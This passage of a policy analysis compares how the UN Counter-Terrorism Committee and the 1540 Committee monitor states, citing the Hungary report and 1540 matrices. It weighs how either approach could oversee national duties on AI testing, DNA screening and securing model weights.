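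The platform's own figures add to the uncertainty. In the same autumn 2025 newsletter, the UN Counter-Terrorism Compact listed 28 CTED country assessments and 861 recommendations for technical assistance. The figure of 28 may refer to countries rather than documents, or may leave out some kinds of report. Meanwhile, the number of visits had grown by June 2026 to more than 220, to more than 122 states, according to CTED, slightly more than its separate announcements suggest. The safest conclusion is that UN agencies can read a substantial minority of the reports and the public can read very few.

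### What a published report contains

Finland released its report at the UN's request. Its interior minister, Maria Ohisalo, told the CTC in November 2020 that she hoped other states would do the same, according to CTED's *Finland briefs the CTC about steps its taken* (2020). Finland had also let CTED share the report with UN partners and sent the committee a detailed account of what it had done about the recommendations.

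Organisations named in a public report can use it, but one praised in a confidential report might never find out. The Network for Religious and Traditional Peacemakers announced in *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate Highlights Reach Out 3 Programming* that the Finnish report cited its Reach Out programme as good practice. The network runs the programme with the charity Finn Church Aid to support people and families affected by radicalisation.

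Few governments followed Finland in publishing their reports. Hungary published its report on 23 July 2026, 13 months after CTED's visit, and CTED still described such reports at that time as not routinely public. CTED's *Report of the Counter-Terrorism Committee on its comprehensive visit to Hungary* is more than 70 pages long and has 72 numbered recommendations, some marked as priorities.

The first priority recommendation concerns the definition of terrorism. Under section 314 of Hungary's Criminal Code, terrorist intent includes an intent to "change or interfere with" another state's constitutional, social or economic order. The CTC objected that the code does not define "social" or "economic" order and sets no minimum level of seriousness for the interference. Prosecutors could therefore apply the offence to political protest or civil disobedience.

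Hungary replied that European rules on terrorism also refer to the social and economic order. The committee accepted this and agreed that the Hungarian offence applies only to a fixed list of serious crimes, which makes it less likely to cover ordinary protesters. But it pointed out that the EU directive sets a much stricter test, covering only acts aimed at "seriously destabilizing or destroying" a country's structures. It kept its recommendation that Hungary review section 314 so that only violent acts committed with terrorist intent count as terrorism.

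Unlike a score for "quality of terrorism legislation", this passage is detailed enough that a Hungarian legislator could draft an amendment from it and a lawyer could disagree with it. The lawyer could do so because the committee prints the government's reply next to its own reasoning.

Other findings are about how agencies work together. The Council requires states to keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists that police, border guards and customs officers can all use. Hungary has no such integrated list. Its Counter-Terrorism Centre manages the classified data, and other agencies have to ask for what they need. The committee recommended an unclassified national list with rules on whom to include and a way for people to challenge their inclusion.

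Hungary's published version omits paragraphs 186 to 192 and recommendations 48 and 52, so the public can read 70 of the 72 recommendations. These gaps are all in the material on border management, though there may be shorter cuts that leave no gap in the numbering. The heading cites a 2021 Council resolution as the authority for the redactions. Still, a government that worries about helping terrorists can remove the most sensitive pages and release the rest.

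Publication also lets outsiders check the assessors' work. One recommendation is that Hungary strengthen "the Customs Committee", which is not on the report's list of Hungarian agencies the team met. This looks like a drafting slip, since Hungary's customs service is the National Tax and Customs Administration. If the report had been confidential, outsiders could not have spotted this small mistake or a larger one.

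Even a published report can contain little about a particular duty. Hungary's criminal law on chemical weapons and dual-use goods gets one paragraph, which summarises the offences without mentioning a prosecution or an inspection. A report at that level of detail would show whether a state had made it a crime to use AI to help terrorists build a weapon, but not whether anyone enforced the law.

### The global survey

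The CTC used to give the public an overview of all states in its global survey. The latest edition, CTED's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021), is 207 pages long. Its summary describes the terrorist threat region by region, from North Africa to South-East Europe, and then covers what states have done on themes including national strategies, criminal justice, foreign terrorist fighters and terrorist financing.

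The survey names countries when it describes attacks, but not when it describes governments' shortcomings. It reports, for instance, growing violence in northern Mozambique and the spread of armed groups across Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. States are also supposed to have plans for deciding which returning foreign fighters to prosecute and how to reintegrate the others. According to the survey, "many States" affected by terrorism "have yet to develop and/or implement" comprehensive strategies for this. Readers can't tell from the survey whether their own government is one of them.

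This was deliberate. Elizabeth Joyce, then head of CTED's section for the Americas and Asia Pacific, explained in *Presentation on the Global Implementation Survey 2021* (2021) that the survey "sometimes names and praises, but never names and shames". The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee did the same in a companion survey on incitement to terrorism, which briefly featured measures taken by Australia, Peru, the Philippines and Nigeria.

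Leaving out names works less well in a small group. Joyce, discussing four states in the Lake Chad Basin, mentioned that two had set up bodies to coordinate the handling of people who had surrendered from the armed group Boko Haram. Anyone who follows the region could probably work out which two had not. An AI survey would have this problem with its most important findings, because so few countries host developers of the most capable models. If CTED wrote that "one State" with such a developer does not require safety tests, readers would guess which one, so CTED would have to either leave out the finding or give up the state's anonymity.

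No newer edition of the survey has appeared. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee says that the Security Council discontinued it in 2021 and that the current mandate does not call for one. CTED still publishes analyses of particular subjects, but the public has lost its only regular comparison of all countries. UN agencies, meanwhile, can read more about individual countries than they could in 2017.

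### What confidentiality buys, and what it costs

CTED can visit a country only if its government consents, so it has reason to make consenting easy. Joyce described its assessments as traditionally part of a "confidential dialogue", which depends on governments being willing to open their systems to scrutiny, answer requests for information and host visits. A government that expected bad publicity might refuse a visit or allow only a carefully managed one.

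Officials may also speak more freely in private. In Hungary, the team learned that when customs officers intercept illegal guns, the police investigate where the weapons came from but do not share their findings with the customs service, which needs them to decide which vehicles to search next. An official might mention an everyday failure like this to a visiting expert but be reluctant to see it in a newspaper.

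It is harder to say how much of this candour depends on secrecy. The Hungarian report contains serious criticism. Civil society groups told the team about intrusive surveillance of activists and collective expulsions of migrants, and the committee "strongly" recommended that Hungary place no undue restrictions on civil society. This shows that a government can accept the publication of such a report, but CTED might have heard or written less if everyone had known from the start that the text would be public. Governments that choose to publish also probably have less to hide, so Finland and Hungary are a poor guide to how others would behave if publication were compulsory.

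After CTED visited Belgium, the country's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) published an announcement titled *UN gives positive assessment of Belgium’s progress in preventing and combating terrorism*. It lists the agencies that took part and mentions progress on legislation and support for victims. It refers to "challenges" without naming any, and it includes none of the committee's findings. The headline may be fair, but Belgian voters and members of parliament have only the government's word for it.

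Even the most serious findings are kept confidential. Joyce told her audience that the committee's assessments had continued to reveal extrajudicial killings, arbitrary detention and torture by security forces and other authorities, but she did not name the countries. Local lawyers and human rights groups therefore cannot use a UN finding that might support their case.

Restricted access to reports also hinders organisations that provide aid, although helping them is one of the main purposes of a visit. Fink, the former CTED official, writes in Global Observatory that even UN bodies gained access to many reports only in the last few years. Some states now release theirs on request, but she considers the process too slow and too political to be of much use to the people designing projects. Agencies that travel with CTED have an advantage over donor governments and charities that do not. UNODC,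 for example, has joined most visits, according to the UAE Mission to the UN, so its staff already know much of what the team found.

Fink adds that companies have almost no access. She now runs the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded, so she has a professional interest in the point. This lack of access would matter more for AI, where compliance would depend mostly on companies. If a monitor found that a country's testing rules were too vague, the firms trying to follow those rules would need to know.

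Some AI findings would still have to stay secret. A detailed account of how a company fails to protect its model weights would show others how to steal them. This justifies removing certain passages, as Hungary did, but not hiding whether a state has passed the necessary law. The 1540 Committee already publishes its matrices, which name the states.

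## How the 1540 Committee monitors states, and how the two systems compare

The 1540 Committee works almost entirely from documents. The main one is the matrix, a long form that the committee's Group of Experts fills in for each UN member, showing which laws and controls the state has against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Anyone can look up a country's matrix on the committee's website. But the matrix does not show whether the laws work, and the experts visit a country only when its government invites them.

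### From a national report to a published matrix

Monitoring starts with a state's report on what it has done, or plans to do, to carry out resolution 1540. All but eight UN members have sent at least one. After that, the Council only encourages states to send more information "when appropriate" or when the committee asks, and how often they do so varies widely. By the end of 2020, the United States had sent seven reports and Bhutan two, the second in March 2013.

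The experts sometimes help a government write its report. In 2017 they went to Mauritania and Timor-Leste, at those states' request, to help draft their first reports, according to the 1540 Committee (2018). This is useful for a small foreign ministry, but it means the experts can assess a state from a document they helped write.

The experts then fill in the matrix. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, most of the information comes from national reports, and the experts add official information from governments, including what governments have told other international organisations. Bhutan's matrix, which the committee approved in December 2020, cites a 2017 customs act. Bhutan had not reported since 2013, so either the experts found the act themselves or Bhutan pointed it out when commenting on the draft.

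An early version of the form had 382 fields, according to the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee*, and some governments complained that it was too complex. The committee approved shorter versions in 2013 and 2017. By a rough count, the form it used in 2020 has 79 rows, about the same as the number of questions in CTED's survey. The rows cover the treaties a state has joined, the acts it has made criminal, its controls on materials, its border and export controls, and the help it wants or offers. About half the rows have six boxes each, because the experts look at the law and its enforcement separately for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

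The state can then comment and add information. Once the experts and the state agree on the contents, the committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it. This gives the state more control over the text than it has over a CTED visit report, which the CTC can adopt while recording the state's disagreement.

### Reading one row

The duty to account for dangerous materials and secure them applies "in production, use, storage or transport", as the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* puts it. The matrix has a row for each combination. One of them is "Measures to account for production". For biological materials, this roughly means knowing who is producing dangerous germs and toxins. The experts can give one of four answers:

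- **X** means that the committee considers the state to have taken a required step, or that there is a specific law or practice to cite as evidence.
- **?** means that the laws cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- **NA** means that the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
- **A blank** means that the experts lack the information to enter an X or a question mark.

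There is no mark for "no".

For the United States, the 1540 Committee (2020) entered an X. The row mainly cites the regulations on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. It also cites National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on research with engineered or synthetic DNA and RNA. The enforcement half of the row also has an X, with a list of criminal provisions and regulations that does not include the NIH guidelines. Those guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money, so a private company that takes none is largely free to ignore them.

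An official drafting a biosecurity law in another country could use this row to find the American rules and copy them. The row doesn't show how many laboratories have registered, how often inspectors visit them, whether any has lost a sample, or whether prosecutors have ever brought a case. Nor does the X mean that the United States has met this duty, since the committee warns in every matrix that a state with an X may still fall short of its obligations in that field.

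Bhutan's entry in the same row is a question mark. The 1540 Committee (2020) cites article 55 of Bhutan's National Environment Protection Act of 2007, which bars anyone from handling a hazardous substance without following the prescribed procedures and safeguards. It isn't obvious that this covers growing anthrax, so the question mark seems fair.

A few rows further down, the boxes for securing biological materials in Bhutan are blank. A blank could mean that Bhutan has no such law, that it has little to secure, or that the experts could not find out. The same rows are marked NA for nuclear materials, with a reference to Bhutan's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. There is no such agency for biological weapons, so a country with few laboratories has no equally simple way to show that a row doesn't apply to it.

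A matrix for AI would have the same problem. The boxes on model testing would look the same for a country with no leading AI developer as for a country that had one and did nothing about testing, unless a new resolution gave the first country a way to declare in binding form that it had no such developer.

Georgia's matrix shows why counting X's is a bad way to compare states. In an older version, the 1540 Committee put an X in the biological box for production and cited a public health law. It cited chapter 5 of that law in eight other biological rows, from storage to physical protection. The chapter may well cover all those subjects, but a researcher adding up the X's would count that one chapter as eight measures.

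The older form also had a row for "Regulations for genetic engineering work", which is blank for Georgia. The form the committee used in 2020 does not have that row, and its section specific to biology has only one row, on licensing and registration. A shorter form is easier for governments to fill in, but this one has no obvious place for a law requiring DNA firms to screen their orders. The closest row for protecting AI model weights is probably "Intangible technology transfers", which covers technology that crosses a border as data or know-how rather than as physical goods. Bhutan's boxes in that row are also blank.

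### Action plans, visits and requests for help

When a matrix shows gaps, the committee encourages the state to write a voluntary national implementation action plan setting out its priorities and how it intends to carry out the resolution's main provisions. Only about a fifth of UN members have submitted one.

Costa Rica is writing its plan now. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that the Organization of American States ran a first workshop in August 2025. At a second workshop in April 2026, funded by Germany, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions worked on turning the government's priorities into specific measures. Officials who might rarely deal with each other, from customs to public health, had to agree on who does what, and that may be worth as much as the plan itself. But the government chose the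 priorities, and if it preferred to leave out an awkward subject, the experts could do little more than suggest adding it.

The committee's visits are mostly for this kind of work. The committee's chair told an open briefing in 2025 that governments invite the experts to discuss their reporting, their action plans or the help they need. In the year to November 2025, the experts visited four states to help review and prepare action plans. CTED made seven visits in 2025, a smaller gap than the difference in staff might suggest. The visits differ more in purpose, since the 1540 experts come to advise on a plan and CTED comes to assess the state and write a report on it.

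The committee also tries to match states that need help with others that can provide it. It has no aid budget of its own. A government sends a request, the committee circulates it to possible donors, and the donors decide whether to respond. Under the procedure it adopted in 2010, the committee was supposed to pass on a request within a week. It updated the system in November 2024 to make it faster.

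The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) lists 46 states and 20 organisations that have offered help, but only five new requests during 2025. Despite these offers, members of the Council complained in March 2026 that developing countries had too little access to assistance, and UNODA describes competition for funds as increasingly tight. An offer listed on the committee's website does not guarantee funding, and a state may not send a request if it expects no answer. A CTED visit has an advantage here because the team identifies what a state needs while potential providers of help are present.

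### Why the committee does not grade states

The committee says that the matrix is "not a tool for measuring compliance" and exists to help states carry out the resolution. One reason is that the experts work from documents, as CTED does in a desk assessment, and can seldom see how officials apply a law. Some entries do describe practice. For example, Georgia's older matrix records that every border checkpoint has radiation detectors and that police and customs officers have had the right training. But matrices draw mainly on what governments report, so this is best treated as Georgia's own account.

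The committee also has no standard to grade against, because each state decides which measures are "appropriate effective". The International Peace Institute reports that critics accused the system of encouraging "paper compliance", in which a government passes a law, gets an X on the committee's form and changes nothing in practice. The background papers for the committee's 2009 review had made a similar point, that effective implementation "means enforcing the law, not just adopting it". The current form has a column for enforcement, but most of its entries cite penalties that courts could impose rather than penalties they have imposed.

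The political obstacle is harder to remove. In a debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2022), Russia's ambassador said the committee "should not become an invigilator, controller or judge" and should not gain powers to interfere in states' internal affairs. He accepted that it should monitor the resolution's implementation and coordinate help for states that ask. China has long held a similar position. In 2017 it wanted states to lead and the committee to avoid setting up new mechanisms, but the United States wanted to "empower" the Group of Experts.

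One determined member can win this argument because the committee, like the CTC, works by consensus. For routine business, the chair can use the no-objection procedure, circulating a proposal in writing instead of holding a meeting and treating silence as agreement. But any of the fifteen members can stop a proposal by objecting, including the ten elected ones, who have no veto in the Council itself.

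The rule also affects what members propose. Laura Navalta, who covers the committee for the British mission to the UN, told UNODA's newsletter that six drafts of the committee's programme of work had failed the year before. The 2026 programme passed on the first draft, with minor changes, partly because its drafters deliberately left out subjects that could cause disagreement.

Not grading states has some advantages. A state must agree to the contents and publication of its matrix, and would be less likely to agree to either if the committee turned the X's into a score. A score might also mislead, as Georgia's eight X's suggest. But the 1540 Committee also doesn't describe the weaknesses of a state's laws, which a monitor can do without scoring them. The CTC did this when it explained why Hungary's definition of terrorism was too broad.

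### Resolution 2663, the first guide and the 2027 review

The Council set the committee's present mandate in resolution 2663, adopted unanimously on 30 November 2022. The mandate runs until 30 November 2032, nearly four years after CTED's expires. The committee's experts can therefore plan further ahead than CTED's staff, but governments that want a stronger committee have fewer chances to renegotiate its terms.

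Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult. Mexico, which chaired the committee, circulated a draft only sixteen days before the vote. After the vote, the United Kingdom and the United States both complained that a single member had blocked a stronger text. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), the American delegate said the chair's proposals would have let the committee and its experts support states "more equitably, consistently and promptly". Neither country named the member that blocked them. Russia is the most likely candidate, given what its ambassador had said that February, although it co-sponsored the final resolution and credited the outcome to every member's flexibility.

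The resolution did make one change that could matter in the long run by encouraging the committee to write voluntary technical reference guides, which states "could take into consideration" when carrying out their duties. The committee approved the first, on national export controls, in September 2025 and published it on its website. CTED had written its own technical guide sixteen years earlier. The new guide is not binding and covers only one of the resolution's requirements. Still, once a committee has described what a good export control system contains, a government will find it a little harder to claim that a much weaker one is "appropriate". A guide to securing biological materials would be the natural next step if members could agree on one.

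A guide on export controls appeared three years after the Council's encouragement, even though many governments already had decades of experience with the subject. A guide to testing AI models would have to describe a practice that changes every few months.

Resolution 2663 also requires two comprehensive reviews of how states are carrying out resolution 1540, each resulting in a report to the Council. The first is due before December 2027 and the second before the mandate ends. The reviews look at progress and gaps across all states, so they are more like the CTC's old global survey than an assessment of one country.

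In December 2025, according to Security Council Report, the committee adopted a "modalities paper" setting out how it will conduct the 2027 review. Members argued over how to conduct the previous review. Russia complained in 2022 that the proposed format concentrated on the committee's own problems instead of current issues in non-proliferation, and that the timetable was too hasty. The United States wanted industry, universities and civil society to take part.

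The experts have begun updating the matrices for the review and have asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026. The United Kingdom plans to redo its matrix from scratch with several government departments. The new matrices should be more current than the 2020 versions. The committee has to allow extra time because the UN has cut translation staff and some posts in the Group of Experts are vacant.

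### The two systems side by side

| | CTC and CTED | 1540 Committee and Group of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a visit | The CTC selects the state, and CTED asks to come | The state invites the experts |
| Consent | Required | Required |
| Standing staff | A directorate, with about forty experts in its early years | Nine expert posts when full |
| Questions asked | 77, plus 24 for states already visited, on counter-terrorism in general | 79 rows in the 2020 form, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
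| Judgement of practice | Yes, from documents and sometimes a short visit | Very little; the matrix records that measures exist |
| Recommendations | Yes; the CTC made 72 to Hungary | None in the matrix; a state may set its own priorities in an action plan |
| Follow-up deadlines | The state reports nine months after it receives the visit report | No regular cycle, only occasional requests for updates |
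| Publication | Visit reports are confidential unless the state releases them | The matrix is public if the state consents |
| Penalties | None | None |
| End of mandate | 5 January 2029 | 30 November 2032 |

On paper, both bodies have hardly any power over a state that refuses to cooperate. No rule requires states to let CTED visit, although France told the Council in 2017 that they "must accept visits by CTED".

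CTED is more intrusive than the 1540 Committee because it takes the initiative. A committee of the Security Council asks governments to accept UN assessors, including governments that would never have thought of inviting them, and they must agree or explain their refusal. CTED then examines practice as well as law, and follows up on its recommendations. A government that neglects a 1540 action plan has broken only its own promise, and no timetable requires it to explain itself.

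Staff numbers account for part of the difference. According to a UN comparison of the committees from around 2010, the CTC also began with a small panel of ten experts. The Council later replaced that panel with CTED, but it has never replaced the 1540 Committee's panel with a similar body. The 1540 panel had eight experts at the time of the comparison and has since gained one post.

CTED generally goes into greater depth, but 1540 matrices cover some subjects in more detail. CTED's report on Hungary dealt with the criminal law on chemical weapons and dual-use goods in one paragraph, whereas a 1540 matrix goes through such laws row by row. A lawyer who wanted to know whether a country had criminalized financing a biological weapon would do better to start with the matrix, which anyone can read without permission.

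The 1540 Committee is clearly more open than the Counter-Terrorism Committee, since it routinely publishes a matrix for each state by name. Governments probably accept this because the matrix records their laws without any finding that they have failed. Few have volunteered to publish CTED's criticism of them, so most might not accept public criticism.

A public matrix would be mostly sufficient for monitoring the first test-case duty, the criminal offence. It would be much less adequate for the duties on testing models and protecting their weights, because a state could get an X by passing a one-page law that no company followed.

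### Joint visits

The two systems can already work together. Experts from the 1540 Committee joined CTC visits to Kazakhstan in May 2016 and Tajikistan in February 2017, according to the United Nations' *Chairs of Security Council Subsidiary Bodies Brief on Anti-terrorism Efforts*. A 1540 Committee expert also joined visits to Armenia and Georgia in July 2018.

CTED spent three days in Armenia checking what the government had done about recommendations from September 2007, and did the same in Georgia the following week. Meanwhile, the 1540 expert held separate meetings with each country's foreign ministry and the agencies that deal with resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee's *Quarterly Message from the Chair* (2018) says the expert told officials about recent developments and, in Armenia, discussed the government's progress on the action plan it adopted in 2015.

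These were closer to two conversations on one trip than to a single assessment. Still, the arrangement is practical. The host government agrees to one visit and gathers its officials once, and the 1540 expert gets into the country without the government first having to invite the 1540 Committee. CTED gets a specialist in a field it covers thinly. Its announcement of a six-day visit to Tajikistan in 2017, for example, listed subjects from terrorist financing to the role of women, but not controls on weapons materials.

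A joint visit could also help fill gaps in the 1540 matrix. Georgia's older matrix has blanks for genetic engineering and for checks on the reliability of staff who handle dangerous materials. An expert in Tbilisi could ask the responsible officials about both in an afternoon. With Georgia's agreement, the answers could go into the public matrix even if CTED's visit report remained confidential. The chair's message does not mention such an exchange and describes the expert mainly as giving information to the Georgians. But neither committee's mandate would prevent one, and resolution 2663 tells the committees to consider coordinating their visits.

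The 1540 Committee's experts do not always join CTED's visits. CTED returned to Tajikistan from 2 to 6 February 2026 to follow up on its 2017 visit. The Anti-Terrorism Center of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, also took part. Its list of the delegation includes UNOCT, UNODC, Interpol, the UN sanctions monitoring team and two regional organisations, but no expert from the 1540 Committee. This may have been due to a staff shortage, since the Group of Experts had unfilled posts at the time.

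## Three views on how closely to monitor AI duties

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a CTED-style body for AI. A few authors want to extend resolution 1540 to AI or build a new framework under the UN, but they say little about how to monitor states. This section therefore has to draw the case for each kind of monitoring from work on terrorism or weapons rather than AI.

A new monitor could assess states closely, as CTED does, or keep a lighter record of their laws and offer help, as the 1540 Committee does. One could also argue for neither, because both systems examine governments, while a few companies control the most capable models.

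### Two explanations for broken rules

How closely to monitor a government depends partly on why it might fail to comply. Heupel (2007), in *Adapting to Transnational Terrorism*, describes two explanations from political science.

The Enforcement School assumes that governments break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Its members recommend thorough monitoring, so that violators expect to be caught, and sanctions that would outweigh the gain. The Management School assumes that most governments mean to comply, and that when they fail, it is because they lack money or trained staff, find the rule unclear, or doubt that other governments are complying. Its members recommend help, explanation and openness, and they think threats make matters worse.

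Heupel found that the Council relied almost entirely on the Management School's methods for resolutions 1373 and 1540. The duties were binding and reached deep into domestic law, but the two committees were gentle. They wrote to governments to explain the rules, looked for gaps in capacity and put governments in touch with donors. They made few visits, mainly to find out what help the host needed. Neither committee had agreed on a formal standard of compliance or recommended sanctions against a state that deliberately ignored its duties. Both tried not to look like sanctions committees because they feared losing governments' confidence, and Council members disagreed about whether to punish anyone at all.

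Heupel returned to this mixture of binding rules and soft methods in *Combining hierarchical and soft modes of governance* (2008). Heupel thought its usefulness would depend on whether Council members could agree on how to carry out such resolutions and whether countries outside the Council got more say in its decisions. Neither condition looks easier to meet for AI, given how far apart the permanent members were in September 2026.

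The 2007 article describes CTED in its early years, and CTED's recent recommendations to Hungary covered much more than a need for help. But one of Heupel's criticisms still holds: the Council has no strategy for a state that lacks the political will to comply.

For AI, the two schools probably describe different countries. A state with no AI industry may have failed to make it a crime to help terrorists with AI because it has too few legal drafters or does not realise that the duty applies to it. Heupel reports that many states with no al-Qaida presence made the same mistake about the UN sanctions on the group, assuming that some of the obligations did not concern them. A letter and a model law might be enough to bring such a state into compliance.

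A state that hosts a leading AI developer has ample legal expertise. If it lets the developer skip testing whether a model can help people make biological weapons, it more likely wants the commercial or military advantage, or fears that a rival is skipping the test too. The Management School's approach can ease that fear somewhat by letting governments see that others are complying. It offers much less against a government that prefers the advantage.

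### Close assessment, as CTED does it

Supporters of this view are mostly people who work in or with the UN's counter-terrorism system, along with governments such as France that want states to accept CTED's visits. None of them seems to have asked for AI duties to be monitored the same way. António Guterres has called for independent oversight of AI, which a CTED-style body could provide, but so could several other kinds of body.

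Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, also asks for "enhanced monitoring systems", either under an updated resolution 1540 or under a new UN resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini addresses weapons that use AI, such as autonomous drones, and expressly leaves aside the ways AI could help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Although the proposal sounds similar to CTED, using it to support close monitoring of the test-case duties would extend it.

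The best argument for close assessment is that a country can have good laws and still carry them out badly. The team in Hungary could not have learned from any statute that the police were keeping their findings on smuggled guns from customs officers. Similarly, a country might require AI developers to test their models but assign the checking of those tests to an office where nobody can interpret the results. An assessor could ask how many specialists the office employs, when it last told a developer to repeat a test, and what it did when a model failed.

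Asking every state the same questions can also show each government whether others are enforcing their rules, which may matter more for AI than for terrorism. Governments rarely gain from being softer on terrorist financing than their neighbours, but they might well gain, at least for a while, from being softer on AI developers. If the same assessors looked at testing rules in the United States and China and found that both governments enforced them, each would have less reason to weaken its own.

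Keeping the reports confidential would not necessarily prevent this. The permanent members of the Security Council always sit on the CTC, so an AI committee built the same way would let the United States and China read the reports on each other even if the public could not. The arrangement would do less for a country such as Canada or South Korea, which would lose access whenever its term on the Council ended. It would also work only if each government trusted the assessors to be as demanding of other countries as of its own.

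Supporters also say that visits make ministries work together and show what help a country needs. AI duties would fall awkwardly across several ministries. A health ministry might license laboratories and a trade ministry control exports, while no one supervised the firms that make synthetic DNA. If a UN team were due in six weeks, officials would at least have to decide who would answer its questions about screening, and they might find that no one was able to.

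This argument for CTED is weaker than it looks. Costa Rica's ministries worked together at a workshop, without an assessor, on the country's plan for implementing resolution 1540. A visit adds a deadline and an outsider who can point out omissions, but a government that already wants to coordinate its ministries can do so without either.

A larger difficulty is that a state may not correct the faults CTED finds. The case for assessment tends to rest on the assumption that it would, which needs its own support. A government that is short of money may act when a donor appears, but one that is deliberately protecting its AI industry could receive a confidential report and carry on.

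Supporters can fairly reply that a fault must be found before it can be fixed, and that a government cannot plead ignorance once it has the report. They could also ask for more than CTED now provides. Heupel describes a forgotten precedent from the sanctions on the Taliban. In 2001 a committee of experts concluded that Afghanistan's neighbours lacked the capacity to apply the sanctions, and recommended a monitoring office with teams of experts stationed in those countries. The Council approved the idea that July, but 9/11 and the war in Afghanistan ended the preparations.

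Stationing teams would make more sense for AI than for counter-terrorism, because only a few countries host the most advanced developers. A resident expert could follow a series of model releases that a three-day visit would miss. But the teams near Afghanistan were supposed to help local authorities that needed it. A government with a leading AI industry would probably see a resident UN team as inspectors, and could refuse it.

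### Lighter monitoring, as the 1540 Committee does it

Russia is the most outspoken defender of a limited 1540 Committee, and China has long taken a similar position, but both were talking about weapons, not AI. On AI, Russia holds that each state should decide its own controls, which seems to rule out close assessment and perhaps even a binding duty.

The idea of applying resolution 1540 to AI comes from a different source, *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024). Punzi argues for widening the resolution to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and recommends guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. Punzi does not discuss how to monitor states, but a natural inference from the proposal is that the existing committee would do so, using its matrices and voluntary action plans.

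Punzi starts from the resolution's definition of a "means of delivery" as a missile, rocket or other unmanned system specially designed to deliver these weapons. An autonomous AI system would count only if someone had designed it for that purpose, which would exclude general-purpose AI that can translate a letter or help design a pathogen. Punzi concludes that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses seem to fall outside the resolution altogether.

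The gap is probably smaller than that. Resolution 1540 also requires states to control "related materials". These include technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, provided that a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put certain model weights on its control list could therefore argue that its existing duties to secure such items and control their export applied to them. The resolution doesn't require governments to list model weights, but an amendment could add that requirement in a sentence or two, without a new committee.

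Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction through propaganda and manipulation, a view the Council is unlikely to adopt. Many governments would object to a duty that broad, and others might welcome it as a reason to censor. The 1540 approach is easier to defend if it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

One reason to prefer lighter monitoring is that states accept a duty more readily when they can choose how to meet it. One country might license AI developers, while another might rely on contracts, liability law or the powers of an existing regulator. Heupel describes a less accommodating monitor, the group that monitored sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban, which told the media about states' failures without consulting those states first. Governments complained, and the Council replaced the group with a team that cooperated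 with them more closely.

If each government can decide what "appropriate" testing means, though, a state gives up very little by agreeing to it. Defenders of the 1540 Committee would answer that nearly every UN member has sent it at least one report, including many that would have rejected a detailed code, and that a weak law is easier to improve than no law. That seems right for the criminal offence in the first test-case duty, but it is less convincing for testing, because a lax government might host the one developer whose model matters.

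Secrecy is another reason for a monitor to work mainly from laws and official statements. Results from testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could show a terrorist which steps it explains well, and a description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. A monitor that never holds such material cannot leak it. CTED removes sensitive passages before publication, but its experts and the fifteen governments on the CTC still see the full text. An AI developer might mind that access more than it would mind publication.

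In *A turn toward experimentalism*, Nance and Cottrell (2013) contrast "trust but verify" with arrangements that are better at finding and solving new problems. They argue that such arrangements may have more potential against threats that keep changing, such as nuclear terrorism. In experimental governance, as the wider literature describes it, the members of an organisation agree on a broad goal, try different ways of reaching it, compare results, and then revise both the methods and the goal.

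Nance and Cottrell's reasoning applies easily to AI, though they were not writing about it. Punzi notes that when OpenAI published its safety framework in late 2023, it rated the risk of its models helping to create these weapons as low, and expected to revise the rating as the models improved. A binding international test written that winter might have included a rating that OpenAI itself considered temporary. Under a looser duty, one country could test whether a model helps beginners carry out laboratory procedures, another could rely on expert questioning, and both could adjust their methods when they saw which one found more problems.

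However, states learn very little from experiments if nobody collects the results. The argument therefore supports letting states choose their methods while asking them to report often and in detail on how those methods worked. The 1540 Committee gives states this freedom, but it has no regular reporting cycle and asks for little reporting of this kind. CTED, with its repeated surveys and revised technical guide, is closer in this respect to what an experimental system needs.

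Its defenders could reply that governments can exchange information without an assessor. Two national testing bodies might share methods far more candidly with each other than with a committee that included their rivals. This would improve on the present system, though it would leave out any government that no other government wanted to exchange information with.

Learning by trial also suits some duties better than others. It suits the screening of DNA orders, where a poor method can be replaced the next year. It is less suited to the fourth test-case duty, where one country's failed experiment could undo everyone else's precautions. Stolen model weights cannot be recovered in any useful sense because, as Nicolini points out, anyone can copy or transfer an AI model at minimal cost.

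### Technical verification or a treaty body instead

Some people want checks that neither UN system provides. Dario Amodei, for example, made proposals to the Council on testing and verification. He was talking about AI, so his argument applies directly. He runs one of the companies that such a system would examine, which gives him relevant knowledge and an obvious interest in how it works.

The argument is that whether a terrorist gets help from a model depends on what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and who has a copy. A developer controls all three until it releases or loses the weights. CTED would examine the government that oversees the developer's regulator, and the 1540 Committee would mostly read the law that set up that regulator. Either could find a country fully compliant while its leading company was making a serious mistake.

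A technical verifier would inspect the company's systems directly. It might run its own tests on a model, check that the company had released the version it tested, examine the security of the computers that store the weights, or count the specialised chips in a data centre to see whether a large training run had gone unreported. None of these checks is straightforward. Nicolini lists the difficulty of verifying how AI systems behave and the speed at which software changes among the main concerns in NATO's publications on AI. A developer might update a model within days of a verifier approving it.

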